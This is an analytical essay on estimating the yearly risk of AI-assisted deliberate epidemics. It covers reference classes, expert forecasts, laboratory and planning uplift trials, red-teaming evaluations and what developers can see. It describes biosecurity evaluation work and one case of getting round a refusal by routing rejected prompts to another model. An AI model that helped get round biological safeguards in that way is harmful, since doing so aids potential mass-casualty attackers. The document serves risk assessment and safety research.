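Past attacks may be more useful for estimating the share of people who would make a serious attempt in a given year, an input to Righetti's six-factor model, because people have at least tried to obtain biological weapons before. A serious attempt here means at least a month of effort.

A database of unconventional attacks lists 13 cases of people pursuing biological agents between 1993 and 2024, leaving out toxins. Among those whose education is known, at least half had a degree. Righetti spreads these cases over about 21 million science graduates and 30 years:

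(13 × 0.5) / (21 million × 30) ≈ 1 in 100 million per person per year

The rate could be too high, because many of these people would not have wanted an epidemic, or too low, because the database misses plots that nobody discovered. Righetti assumes that these errors roughly cancel, then compares the result with several other reference classes.

| Reference class | Evidence | Attempts per person per year |
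|---|---|---|
| People pursuing biological agents, 1993–2024 | 13 cases, about half by graduates | 1 in 100 million |
| Groups that might have chosen an epidemic weapon if they could, 1970–2024 | About 2.5 cases, after weighting doubtful ones | 1 in 450 million |
| Plots to kill an American president since 1945 | 32 plots | 1 in 400 million |
| Airline pilots who crashed on purpose, 1970–2024 | 6 attempts | 1 in 3 million |
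| American mass shootings, 1976–2018 | 845 shootings | 1 in 12 million |
| Americans acting on beliefs that could justify an epidemic | Estimates of how many hold such beliefs and how many would act | 1 in 2 billion |

None of these closely matches what Righetti wants to measure. A pilot can decide to crash in seconds, while making a virus takes months, so Righetti treats the rate for pilots as a ceiling and assumes epidemic terrorism is at least ten times rarer. The estimate based on beliefs relies partly on the size of online forums, where many members are not serious. It implies one attempt by an American adult every ten years, with a 90% interval from seven months to 180 years.

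The main text of Righetti's report gives a rate of about 1 in 10 million for presidential plots, ten times the rate for biological agents, but this looks like a slip. The United States has had about 175 million adults on average since 1945, or some 13 billion person-years. The 32 plots in that period give the rate of 1 in 400 million shown in the table and in Righetti's own appendix. Recorded plots against presidents were therefore about four times rarer than recorded pursuits of biological agents. The main text also summarises the biological cases as two in 30 years, or two per 200 million person-years, but two cases in 30 years among 20 million graduates would be closer to 1 in 300 million.

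The slip may have affected the final estimate. The model uses a rate of 1 in 33 million for science graduates, almost exactly midway on a logarithmic scale between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million. Righetti doesn't say the rate came from this midpoint, but if it did, replacing 1 in 10 million with 1 in 400 million would lower it to 1 in 200 million. Similar cuts for the other two groups would then lower the yearly chance of an epidemic from 0.15% to about 0.025%. The rate of intent in the appendix for an ordinary person is even lower, at one in a billion.

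Righetti's 90% interval for this rate runs from 1 in 3 million to 1 in 300 million, so the model allows for errors of this size in either direction. The reference classes can still help rule out extreme answers. For example, two respondents to a survey Righetti draws on thought that one person in 1,000 would spend a month trying to start an epidemic in 2026, which would make such attempts far more common than mass shootings.

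### Attempts that nobody recorded

Public records probably miss most attempts, as estimates for the poison ricin suggest. American sources list about eight public incidents involving ricin this century, or 0.3 a year. Some specialists told Righetti that more than ten people a year intend to use it, over 30 times the public figure. The police may stop a plot without announcing it, and American state and local forces have no general duty to report ideological crimes that they prevent.

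If people who want to start epidemics were just as under-recorded, Righetti's model would put the yearly chance of an epidemic at about 4.5% instead of 0.15%. The chance of 50 years without one would then be only about 10%. A large number of hidden attempts is therefore hard to reconcile with the absence of epidemics, unless attempts succeed less often than Righetti thinks. That absence limits the number of attempts multiplied by their chance of success, but doesn't show which of the two is low. A government with secret files on failed plots could estimate the two separately much better than a researcher can.

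Ricin cases may also be a poor guide to mass-casualty attacks. Someone who wants to poison one person has very different aims from someone who wants to kill thousands of strangers, and the police may find one kind of case easier to keep quiet than the other.

Attempts also tend to come in waves. Jihadist attacks in Western countries rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 in the 2010s, and people with no direct link to a group carried out half of them. Some studies find that news coverage of suicides and mass shootings leads to imitation. Suppose the yearly chance of a biological attack were 5% during one decade of every century and zero the rest of the time. The average would be 0.5% a year, but 50 quiet years between waves would be no evidence about the next wave. The 3/n bound assumes a constant rate, so it would not limit the estimate of risk during that wave.

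Nobody can reliably predict what starts a wave. COVID-19 showed how much damage a virus can do, yet it doesn't seem to have made ISIS or al-Qaeda more interested in biological weapons. That is mildly reassuring about organised groups, but Righetti's model is about individuals, who might respond differently.

### Asking the experts

Because the record contains so few attacks, most estimates rely on expert judgement. In 2005 the American senator Richard Lugar published a survey in which experts put the chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack over the next five years at 50%, according to Righetti. No catastrophe followed, but insurgents in Iraq used toxic gas in several bombings in 2006 and 2007, so whether the predicted attack happened depends on what counts as an attack. Even if there had clearly been no attack, that would have proved little about the forecast's accuracy,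 because events given a 50% chance should fail to happen about half the time.

Later surveys asked more precise questions. In a 2022 tournament, specialists and superforecasters estimated the chance that a genetically engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of the world's population. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) converts their answers into average yearly rates:

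| | 2023–2030 | 2030–2050 | 2050–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pathogen, superforecasters | 0.04% | 0.06% | 0.05% |
| Engineered pathogen, specialists | 0.18% | 0.35% | 0.05% |
| Other pathogens, superforecasters | 0.07% | 0.06% | 0.04% |
| Other pathogens, specialists | 0.14% | 0.21% | 0.07% |

For the years up to 2050, the specialists' figures for engineered pathogens are four to six times the superforecasters'. The gap is smaller for other pathogens, which have a long history. Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, describes the same pattern in the tournament's questions about larger catastrophes. Superforecasters generally gave lower figures than specialists, but the two groups nearly agreed on natural pathogens, at 1% and 0.85%. People with different training seem to reach similar answers when they have the same record to consult.

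The largest survey on AI and biological risk is *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), which Righetti used to estimate laboratory success. Its 46 specialists and 22 superforecasters also estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how that chance would change in 13 scenarios about what AI could do.

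| Scenario | Median specialist's chance for 2028 |
|---|---|
| No condition | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make a known virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI and checks on orders of genetic material | 0.4% |

The safeguards in the last row would require developers to keep their most advanced models private and make their restrictions hard to bypass. Suppliers of genetic material would have to screen customers and orders. The result suggests that specialists consider the extra risk largely preventable, but they were judging safeguards that work as described.

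Of the specialists surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 78% had a doctorate, and 59% knew both biosecurity and practical laboratory work. The institute recruited them from leading laboratories, a biological engineering network, think tanks and workshops on AI and biosecurity. People who attend such workshops may be more worried than other biologists, or they may know more about the danger, and the survey doesn't show which.

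The estimates for 2028 are also hard to reconcile with the earlier tournament. The tournament's specialists gave engineered pathogens a 0.18% yearly chance, before 2030, of killing more than 1% of the world's population, or about 80 million people. The specialists in 2025 gave a 0.3% yearly chance of any human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. If both were right, more than half of the human-caused epidemics that kill 100,000 people would go on to kill 80 million. The share is far lower for natural epidemics. The two surveys had different participants, so no individual was necessarily inconsistent, but at least one of the medians is probably far from the true value.

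### A condition that had already come true

Most of the specialists thought AI would reach the abilities in the scenarios between 2030 and 2040. Williams and colleagues then gave the virology test to human teams and found that OpenAI's o3, a model from April 2025, matched the best team. The specialists had expected this to take at least five years longer.

If their conditional forecasts were sound, they should have raised their estimate of the chance of an epidemic in 2028 to about 1.5% as soon as they heard that AI had passed the test. Someone who gives 0.3% overall, and 1.5% if AI passes the test by early 2026, can consistently give AI at most a one in five chance of passing by then, so learning that it has already passed should change their forecast a great deal.

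A later survey suggests that forecasters as a group made no such change. Some time after August 2025, Parry, Williams and colleagues questioned 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity specialists and 17 virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. They asked how likely it was that people would cause an outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $1 trillion of damage. The median answer was again 0.3%.

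Some of these forecasters may not have known about the test result. Others may have decided that, if a chatbot could pass so early, the test was a worse guide to real danger than they had thought. That would be reasonable, but it would mean that the fivefold increase in the earlier survey was partly a guess about what the test measured. A developer that had based its safety plan on 1.5% would have been using a figure that forecasters stopped endorsing once the condition was met.

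The forecasters in the later survey disagreed widely, which the median does not show. The middle half of their answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold difference, with a quarter of the answers below that range and a quarter above.

### Testing the forecasters on a laboratory trial

Parry and colleagues had a rare chance to check their forecasters' predictions against an actual result. The non-profit Active Site was running a trial in which novices attempted laboratory tasks, some with AI models and the internet and others with the internet alone. The forecasters predicted what share of each group would complete three core tasks.

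| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| All forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Most forecasters expected AI to help substantially, but the trial found no significant difference between its groups. The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, even though they knew the laboratory work best. Perhaps they had forgotten how hard it is for a beginner. None of the differences between groups of forecasters was statistically significant, and with only 17 virologists, they could be partly due to chance.

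Specialists in the earlier survey had underestimated how well AI would do on a written test, but forecasters in this case overestimated how much it would help people with laboratory work. An analyst therefore can't correct expert forecasts by moving them all in the same direction.

Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again after seeing the result and one another's forecasts. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the probability of a large outbreak, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Parry and colleagues had also asked what the forecasters would think if a repeat of the trial found that 25% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 5% of the other group. The median forecast in that case was 0.7%. It was 1.3% if half of the novices succeeded.

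So forecasters treat such trials as evidence about catastrophic risk, and they can say in advance how much a given result would change their estimates. This is useful to a developer, which can run a trial but can't observe an epidemic rate. It doesn't show, however, that forecasters would change their estimates by the right amount, and estimates that respond consistently to evidence could still all be ten times too high.

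### What agreement between forecasters is worth

Righetti's eleven reviewers appear to support the original estimate. Righetti paid six specialists and five superforecasters $1,000 or $400 each to spend about five hours on the model. Their median estimates were a 0.1% yearly chance of an epidemic without AI assistance and 0.6% with it, compared with Righetti's 0.15% and 1.05%. The reviewers' 90% intervals were 0.01% to 1% without AI assistance and 0.1% to 3.3% with it.

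The medians don't show how much the reviewers disagreed on some factors. For several, one reviewer's 90% interval didn't overlap with another's, so at least one of them had to be wrong about where the plausible values lay. Similar estimates of the overall risk can also rest on different inputs. The median specialist thought that 350,000 people would be able to carry out an attack with AI assistance, about a third of Righetti's 981,000, but put the yearly risk at 0.6%, more than half of Righetti's figure.

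The reviewers had also seen Righetti's draft. Righetti chose the five superforecasters on the institute's recommendation, because they had given good answers in the 2025 survey. Righetti helped write that survey, and the model relies on it. The model, the survey and the review share people, sources and framing, so they can't count as three separate confirmations.

A standard formula shows how much this matters. If n forecasters make errors of similar size, and ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two of them, their average is only as accurate as that of this many independent forecasters:

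n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

If reviewers' errors have a correlation of 0.5, eleven reviewers are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones. All 68 people in the 2025 survey would be equivalent to just under two, and adding more forecasters could never raise the figure above two. Nobody knows the true correlation, but people who read the same papers about the same few attacks are unlikely to make independent mistakes. A developer would therefore learn more from one new source of evidence than from another hundred forecasters who rely on the existing sources.

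Parry and colleagues found that their forecasters' estimates moved much closer together in the second survey. The trial result was new evidence that gave the forecasters a good reason to converge. Seeing everyone else's answers may also have drawn outliers towards the middle, which makes a group look more certain without giving it more information about epidemics. Because the forecasters saw the trial result and each other's answers at the same time, the survey can't show how much each contributed.

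### Does forecasting skill extend to rare events?

When forecasters disagree, one option is to trust those with the best record. Parry and colleagues ranked theirs by accuracy on 12 questions about what novices would do in a laboratory, then looked at the top 15, a group of ten superforecasters and five biosecurity specialists. Before learning the trial's result, this group gave a large outbreak a median probability of 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for all the forecasters. But they still disagreed widely about the risk, with the middle half of their answers running from 0.01% to 0.725%, a range of more than 70-fold.

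Ordinary forecasting tournaments give people little practice with such small probabilities. Many use the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is the squared difference between the forecast and what happened, counting an event as 1 and a non-event as 0. If an event doesn't happen, the penalty is 0.25 for a forecast of 50% and 0.16 for a forecast of 40%, a difference of 0.09. The penalties for forecasts of 1% and 0.1% differ by only about 0.0001. A forecaster could therefore be wrong by a factor of ten on every rare event and still rank near the top.

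A better test would use hundreds of unrelated rare events, such as dam failures, bank collapses and coups in stable countries. Suppose one forecaster gave each of 350 events a 0.15% chance of happening within a year, and another gave each a 1% chance. If none happened, the results would favour the lower forecasts by about 20 to 1. Getting as much evidence from forecasts of a single kind of attack would take 350 years without an attack. The Forecasting Research Institute says it is working on ways to improve forecasts of low-probability events.

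Such a test could identify people who handle small probabilities carefully, and a developer would have good reason to prefer their estimates. Its main weakness is that forecasters can look up how often dams have failed, but to estimate the chance of a deliberate epidemic they would have to start from 13 recorded pursuits of biological agents and an unknown number of secret ones.

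## Whether help measured in tests reaches real attackers

Developers can directly test only one factor in Righetti's model, laboratory success, and the big developers base their biological thresholds on such tests. The tests use volunteers, written plans and harmless materials, so developers still have to judge how much of the measured help somebody planning an attack would get.

### What each kind of test leaves out

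| Test | What happens | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge benchmark | An AI system answers set questions, and researchers compare its score with experts' scores | A person who has to ask the right questions and act on the answers |
| Expert red-teaming | Specialists try to get dangerous help from the system and rate it | A comparison group, and users who can't spot mistakes |
| Planning trial | Volunteers write a plan with or without the system, and experts grade it | Carrying out the plan |
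| Laboratory trial | Volunteers do physical tasks with or without the system | Getting materials, staying hidden, and every stage after the laboratory |

AI systems now beat most experts on the written tests. The Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, has 322 questions about experiments that have gone wrong. Leading virologists averaged 22% on the parts they took, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. SecureBio gave the test to GPT-6 Astra before its release in September 2026, and the model scored 57.8%, as OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports. (A system card is the document in which a developer describes a new model's safety tests.)

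Novices get less out of these models than the models' own test scores suggest. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a study from the American firm Scale AI, gave novices biology problems to solve on a computer. They got about 5% right with the internet alone and over 17% with AI. The study reports a 4.16-fold improvement, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but this is a ratio of odds, and the share of correct answers rose closer to three and a half times. On the virology test, novices with AI scored 28%, while the latest models scored 55% to 61% on their own. Some of that gap may come from differences between the models, but the novices probably also asked poor questions or rejected good answers.

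Refusals make the scores harder to interpret. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on 60 unpublished multiple-choice questions about know-how that specialists pick up from colleagues or at the bench. The model got 63% right, compared with 80% for the experts' most common answers. But it declined many questions, and its score rises to 90% if every refusal counts as correct, or to about 86% if the refused questions are left out. OpenAI may retire this test because models could be close to its ceiling, where it can no longer distinguish a dangerous new model from the one before.

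Red-teaming results depend heavily on who does the rating. In September 2026, Anthropic had specialists rate Claude Mythos 5.1 on a scale from 0 (nothing useful beyond textbooks and a simple web search) to 4 (insight that few experts in the world could offer). The biologists' median was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two of the three chemists gave it a 3, and the third gave it a 0. An expert may also give a low score to advice that a beginner would find very useful, or a high score to advice that only an expert could use safely. Anthropic observed that people who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others carried them into their later work.

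### Plans on paper

The first planning trials found that AI help had little effect. In 2024, Mouton, Lucas and Guest of the American think tank RAND published *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, in which 36 experts, students and novices planned attacks using the internet, either alone or with one of two AI models. Plans made with one model scored slightly lower than internet-only plans, and plans made with the other scored slightly higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. The models' refusals also hindered the participants.

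OpenAI ran a trial the same year with 50 PhD biologists and 50 students, using a research version of GPT-4 that refused fewer requests. Access to the model raised accuracy by 0.88 points out of 10 for the biologists and by 0.25 for the students. Neither increase was statistically significant. The models in both trials are now several generations old.

Newer models make a clearer difference. In a 2025 trial by Anthropic, PhD biologists who used Claude Opus 4.5 scored about twice as high on a virology planning task as those with only the internet. In April 2026, Anthropic reported a similar trial of Claude Mythos Preview, in which biologists had 16 hours to write a complete laboratory plan. Graders checked each plan for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the plan fail. The 12 biologists who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, significantly better than the six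 with only the internet. Ten who used an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 6.6. Nobody produced a complete plan, and the best plan had two critical failures.

A plan with four critical failures is as useless as one with seven, but the lower average could still matter. If failures occurred independently, their number would roughly follow a Poisson distribution, and the chance of a plan with none would be e^(−average):

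- average of 6.6 failures: e^(−6.6) ≈ 0.14%
- average of 4.3 failures: e^(−4.3) ≈ 1.4%
- average of 1.8 failures, Anthropic's mark for a notable result: e^(−1.8) ≈ 17%

The chance of a flawless plan could have risen tenfold without any of the 12 participants producing one. The real chance is probably below 1.4%, because the number of failures varied less between plans than a Poisson distribution would predict. Small groups also make the averages unreliable. People using Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 failures, fewer than those using the newer Opus 4.6, perhaps because they could spread their 16 hours over four days and the others had three.

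Anthropic's later trials tested whether AI can replace specialist knowledge. The June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 describes five teams of non-experts who wrote plans for a biological catastrophe. They reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but every plan had critical gaps. In a separate exercise on protecting a crop from disease, two of three teams led by general biologists beat all three teams led by specialists. The teams took 16 hours to do work that graders estimated would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1, the specialists did slightly better. With five or six teams, either result could be due to chance, although the graders of the second exercise couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart.

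Anthropic concluded in August 2026 that Claude Fable 5, released alongside Mythos 5, could give a malicious actor significant help that was not available anywhere else. The biological evaluations in the models' system card all took place on paper or on a computer, so they are good evidence of help with planning but much weaker evidence of help with laboratory work.

### Beginners in a laboratory

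The best evidence on physical work is the Active Site trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Its result surprised most of the forecasters. The researchers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly gave 77 of them access to AI models as well as the internet. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. Everyone could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. The staff told them what to achieve but not how, and the people who graded the work didn't know who had used AI.

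The trial used the best models available from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in mid-2025, including Claude Opus 4 and o3. GPT-5 became available partway through. Using the trial to judge Mythos 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra therefore means relying on results from models more than a year older.

Only four people with AI (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) succeeded on the three core tasks, which together modelled the main steps of making a virus. The AI group did better at growing cells, the easiest of the three, with 69% succeeding compared with 55% of the internet group. This difference fell just short of statistical significance. It was significant among people who attended nearly every session (80% compared with 63%), but Hong and colleagues tested several tasks, which makes one positive result weaker evidence.

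The researchers also divided the work into 22 steps. For 21 of them, more people in the AI group than in the group without AI reached the step. But the steps aren't independent. Anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones, so a few strong participants could put a group ahead at many steps. After seeing the data, the researchers combined all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The most reasonable reading is that AI probably helped a little, but the trial was too small to show how much.

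### How many volunteers are enough

Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (the trial's power) and no more than a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. If p₁ is the success rate without AI and p₂ the rate with it, the number of people needed in each group is approximately:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where the two numbers come from the two error rates. For a rise from 1% to 11%, the formula gives about 85 people per group, and a slightly more exact version gives nearly 90. For a rise from 1% to 2%, it gives about 2,300. The difference between the rates is ten times smaller, and because the formula squares it, that alone would make the trial 100 times larger. The actual increase is about 27 times because results vary less when successes are rarer.

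Hong and colleagues planned their trial on the assumption that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, but success was much rarer. If AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it. An 80% chance would have required around 400 people per group.

Larger trials are expensive but possible. In an account published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, a researcher who worked on the trial puts its cost at $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant. At that rate, a trial with 2,300 people in each group would cost about $57 million, though the true figure would be lower because most of the costs are fixed. Time may be a bigger obstacle, since four new frontier models came out during the trial. The researcher suggests running such trials about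 twice a year to check the faster tests that developers use before each release.

A rise in the chance of success that is too small for most trials to detect can still matter when many people might benefit from it. Righetti counts 20 million science graduates with the money to attempt an attack. If AI raised their chance of laboratory success from 1% to 2%, another 200,000 could make a virus. At those rates, a trial with 75 people in each group would on average record less than one extra success.

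Olvera, in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, makes a more reassuring argument. If an attack takes seven steps and each has a 50% chance of working, the attempt has less than a 1% chance of succeeding, and help with some of the steps leaves that chance very low. That is true for any one attacker. But if AI raised three of the steps from 50% to 70%, the overall chance would rise from 0.8% to 2.1%. The expected number of successful attacks would nearly triple, even though most attempts would still fail.

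The Active Site result counts against the 10-point gain in Righetti's scenario, at least for beginners using mid-2025 models. A standard calculation from the nine successes puts AI's true effect on the success rate between a fall of ten percentage points and a rise of seven. But each point adds 780 expected deaths a year in Righetti's model, so a seven-point rise would still add more than 5,000.

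That conversion assumes AI adds the same number of percentage points whatever a person's starting chance of success. If AI multiplies the chance instead, the trial's estimate of 1.4 would raise Righetti's 1% to 1.4% and add about 330 deaths a year. The top of the interval, 2.62, would add about 1,300. The same experiment can therefore support figures that differ by a factor of more than ten, depending on how an analyst applies the result to people with a different starting chance.

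Planning trials in which everyone fails set even looser limits on the true success rate. Under the 5% standard used for quiet years, that rate could still be as high as 22% if all 12 people fail, and as high as 45% if all five of Anthropic's teams do. The graders' detailed comments suggest that the real rates are much lower, but the failure count alone can't show that.

### The dispute over hands-on skill

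Many biologists attribute the gap between test scores and laboratory results to tacit knowledge, the hands-on skill that texts don't convey. For example, an experienced scientist may notice that cells look unhealthy without being able to explain how they can tell. If tacit knowledge is the main barrier to making biological weapons, a model that only produces text can't remove that barrier.

Brent and McKelvey (2025), in the RAND paper *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that this belief is falsely reassuring. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who managed complex chemical work to build a bomb, and past efforts to write down the steps for producing viruses. They use such cases to identify what makes technical projects succeed, and argue that AI models can describe those elements in words. They also held long conversations with three models from 2024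 and judged that the models gave accurate guidance for recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA.

Brent and McKelvey's evidence shows that models can give good answers, but not how many people could follow them. The Norwegian case shows that one determined person can learn difficult chemistry, but nobody knows how many others tried something similar and gave up, and living cells can fail in ways that chemicals don't. Brent and McKelvey also judged the answers as experts, which doesn't test whether a beginner could use them.

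The strongest reply is Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*. A Soviet plant in Kazakhstan received detailed protocols and samples for a weapon that scientists in Russia had already developed, yet its staff needed five years to produce it. They filled the gaps in their knowledge only when the original scientists came to work beside them, and then spent three more years adapting the process to local equipment and conditions. The paper argues that some of the necessary knowledge belongs to a team and disappears when the team breaks up, so no instructions could contain all of it. A beginner would also struggle to tell good instructions from bad ones.

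This is strong evidence about weapons programmes, but it applies less directly to the attack Righetti models. The Soviet plant had to manufacture a weapon on an industrial scale. Someone releasing a virus that spreads from person to person might need far less of it, and so could skip some of the stages where the Soviet staff struggled. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's point about judging instructions applies to both cases.

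The Active Site trial gives each side some support. Growing cells was supposed to depend heavily on tacit knowledge, yet more than half of the internet group succeeded. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, which suggests that beginners can learn some hands-on skills by watching videos. Participants had much more trouble assembling DNA. Part of the difficulty was choosing the right materials, and the models often recommended the wrong ones. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, told the Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

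SecureBio and RAND later analysed the participants' conversations with the models. They found frequent incorrect advice and concluded that tacit knowledge was not the only barrier, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*. This makes the trial less reassuring about newer models, because to the extent that beginners failed because of bad advice, a more accurate model could raise their success rate even if their hands-on skill stayed the same.

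### How attackers differ from volunteers

The volunteers had several advantages over a real attacker. Active Site gave them a working laboratory and an inventory of materials, and it turned off the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests. They could also work openly, while an attacker would have to find equipment and supplies without attracting attention. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley notes that secrecy tends to make covert programmes worse at learning. The volunteers also worked on separate, simplified tasks and never had to combine them into one project.

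The participants also had disadvantages compared with real attackers. Hong and colleagues barred them from studying the tasks outside the sessions, so they had at most 156 hours to work on them. An attacker could spend a year on the work, wait for a better model or ask an expert for help under some pretext. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work for a model to examine, and a more motivated person might have learned to use the models better. But within the trial, people who used AI more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells.

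Pay may have made the volunteers more persistent than most attackers would be. They earned an hourly wage and a bonus for finishing, and 84% attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions. Righetti expects that only about a third of would-be attackers who initially commit to a month would last three months.

Safeguards would reduce the help attackers receive, but by an unknown amount. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that the OpenAI model refused 66% of high-risk biological prompts, while the best models refuse over 90%. The share of attackers stopped could be lower or higher than the share of prompts refused, because some attackers would rephrase a question until they got an answer, and others would need so many answers that a few refusals could stop them.

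Selection is harder to correct for, because attackers are not a random sample of students. Suppose AI adds 10 percentage points to the success rate of unusually careful and persistent people and does nothing for anyone else. If one volunteer in ten is like that, a trial will measure an average uplift of one point. The average uplift among serious attackers would be five points if half of them are like that, but 0.2 points if only one in 50 is. Attackers might well be worse than average. David Manheim, who founded a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, said in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that most people don't want to commit terrorism. According to the article, those who do rarely have deep biological expertise.

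PhD biologists account for about three-quarters of the baseline risk in Righetti's model, but there seems to be no published laboratory trial of how much AI helps experienced biologists. If AI doubled PhD biologists' chance of laboratory success and changed nothing else, the model's yearly chance of an epidemic would rise from about 0.15% to 0.27%. A trial with beginners couldn't detect any of that increase. METR's author wants researchers to start designing trials for experts now, but acknowledges that experts are harder to recruit and that success at new research is harder to define.

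Because PhDs account for so much of the baseline risk, even a large, well-measured uplift for beginners would increase the total risk by a smaller multiple. If science graduates became five times as likely to succeed in the laboratory and nothing else changed, the yearly chance of an epidemic in Righetti's model would rise about 1.8-fold. Forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues expected a similar rise, roughly twofold, if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold advantage. The agreement is encouraging, but the two estimates are not independent, because Righetti was also a senior author of the trial.

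After learning the 2025 result, the forecasters expected 7% of an AI group to complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. If the internet group stayed at 6.6%, a trial would need about 650 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting even the 2030 difference.

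## What a single developer can and cannot see

Even a trial large enough to settle how much AI helps beginners would improve only one of the figures in Righetti's model. A developer would have to get better figures for most of the other factors from somebody else.

### Who holds the evidence

| Factor | What the developer knows | Who knows more |
|---|---|---|
| People with the means to try | Very little | Universities and statistical agencies |
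| Laboratory success | How its own models perform in trials, with and without safeguards | Independent laboratories, on success without AI |
| Operational success | How good a plan its model can help someone write | Police, intelligence services and suppliers of genetic material |
| Intent | Suspicious requests from its own users | Police and intelligence services, which have files on foiled plots |
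| Chance that an attack becomes an epidemic | Almost nothing | Virologists and health agencies |
| Deaths in an epidemic | Almost nothing | Health agencies and epidemiologists |

A developer is best placed to measure laboratory success, because nobody else can test its unreleased models without permission. Evidence on operational success is scattered across organizations. A supplier that screens orders for genetic material knows which customers it turned away, the police know which plots they stopped, and an AI developer may have logs of conversations with the same people. Unless they share this information, each has only part of the evidence.

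AI agents can now combine specialised biological software from several suppliers in one piece of work, which scatters the evidence further. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) advises developers to monitor how their own agents use such tools, but accepts that they can't monitor wider use of the tools. It concludes that no single organisation can manage the combined risk.

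A developer can even be wrong about its own safeguards. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that from May 2025 to April 2026 its biological filters had not run on the platforms it uses to collect human feedback. About 50,000 people had access during that period, and they generated some 133 million exchanges. Any estimate for the period that assumed the filters covered all of Anthropic's traffic would have been wrong.

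### What usage logs show

Usage logs are the only source of information about intent that developers have and governments mostly lack. In September 2026, Anthropic published a report on misuse of its models, including five cases of biological research that concerned the company. It found about 35 potentially concerning research efforts in 30 days of activity, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*. The people in the five cases were working scientists, and Anthropic could not tell whether any of them meant harm.

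Righetti's figures suggest how few of the 35 could be serious attempts to start an epidemic. Multiplying the number of people in each group by its rate of intent gives the number of attempts to expect in a year, worldwide and without AI:

150,000 × 0.3 per million + 20 million × 0.03 per million + 200 million × 0.01 per million ≈ 2.6

If that is roughly right, nearly all of the 35 efforts in one month at one company were something else, such as vaccine research or work for a state, which Righetti's model excludes. If Righetti's rates are far too low, more of the 35 could be dangerous. The logs don't show which is true, because they record people's requests but not their purposes. In The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's work on threats, said of a case involving a military institution that the company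 did not know whether anyone meant to turn the research into a weapon.

The logs are better evidence of what the models can do. But Anthropic cautioned that the cases couldn't show that anyone would ever use that capability to make a weapon, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*.

A developer also usually can't see what users do after it blocks them. According to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*, Anthropic refused a request in one of the five cases and later discovered that the researchers were using a platform that automatically passed rejected prompts to another AI model. A refusal looks like a success in the developer's own statistics, even if a competitor's model answers the same request seconds later.

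### When every developer's contribution looks like zero

Suppose three developers offer comparable models that together raise the yearly chance of an epidemic from 0.15% to 1.0%, much as in Righetti's main scenario. If one developer withdraws its model, attackers can use the other two, and the risk stays close to 1.0%. Each developer can therefore truthfully report that its marginal risk, the difference its model makes, is almost zero, and the three reported risks add up to almost zero even though the models together raise the risk by 0.85 percentage points.

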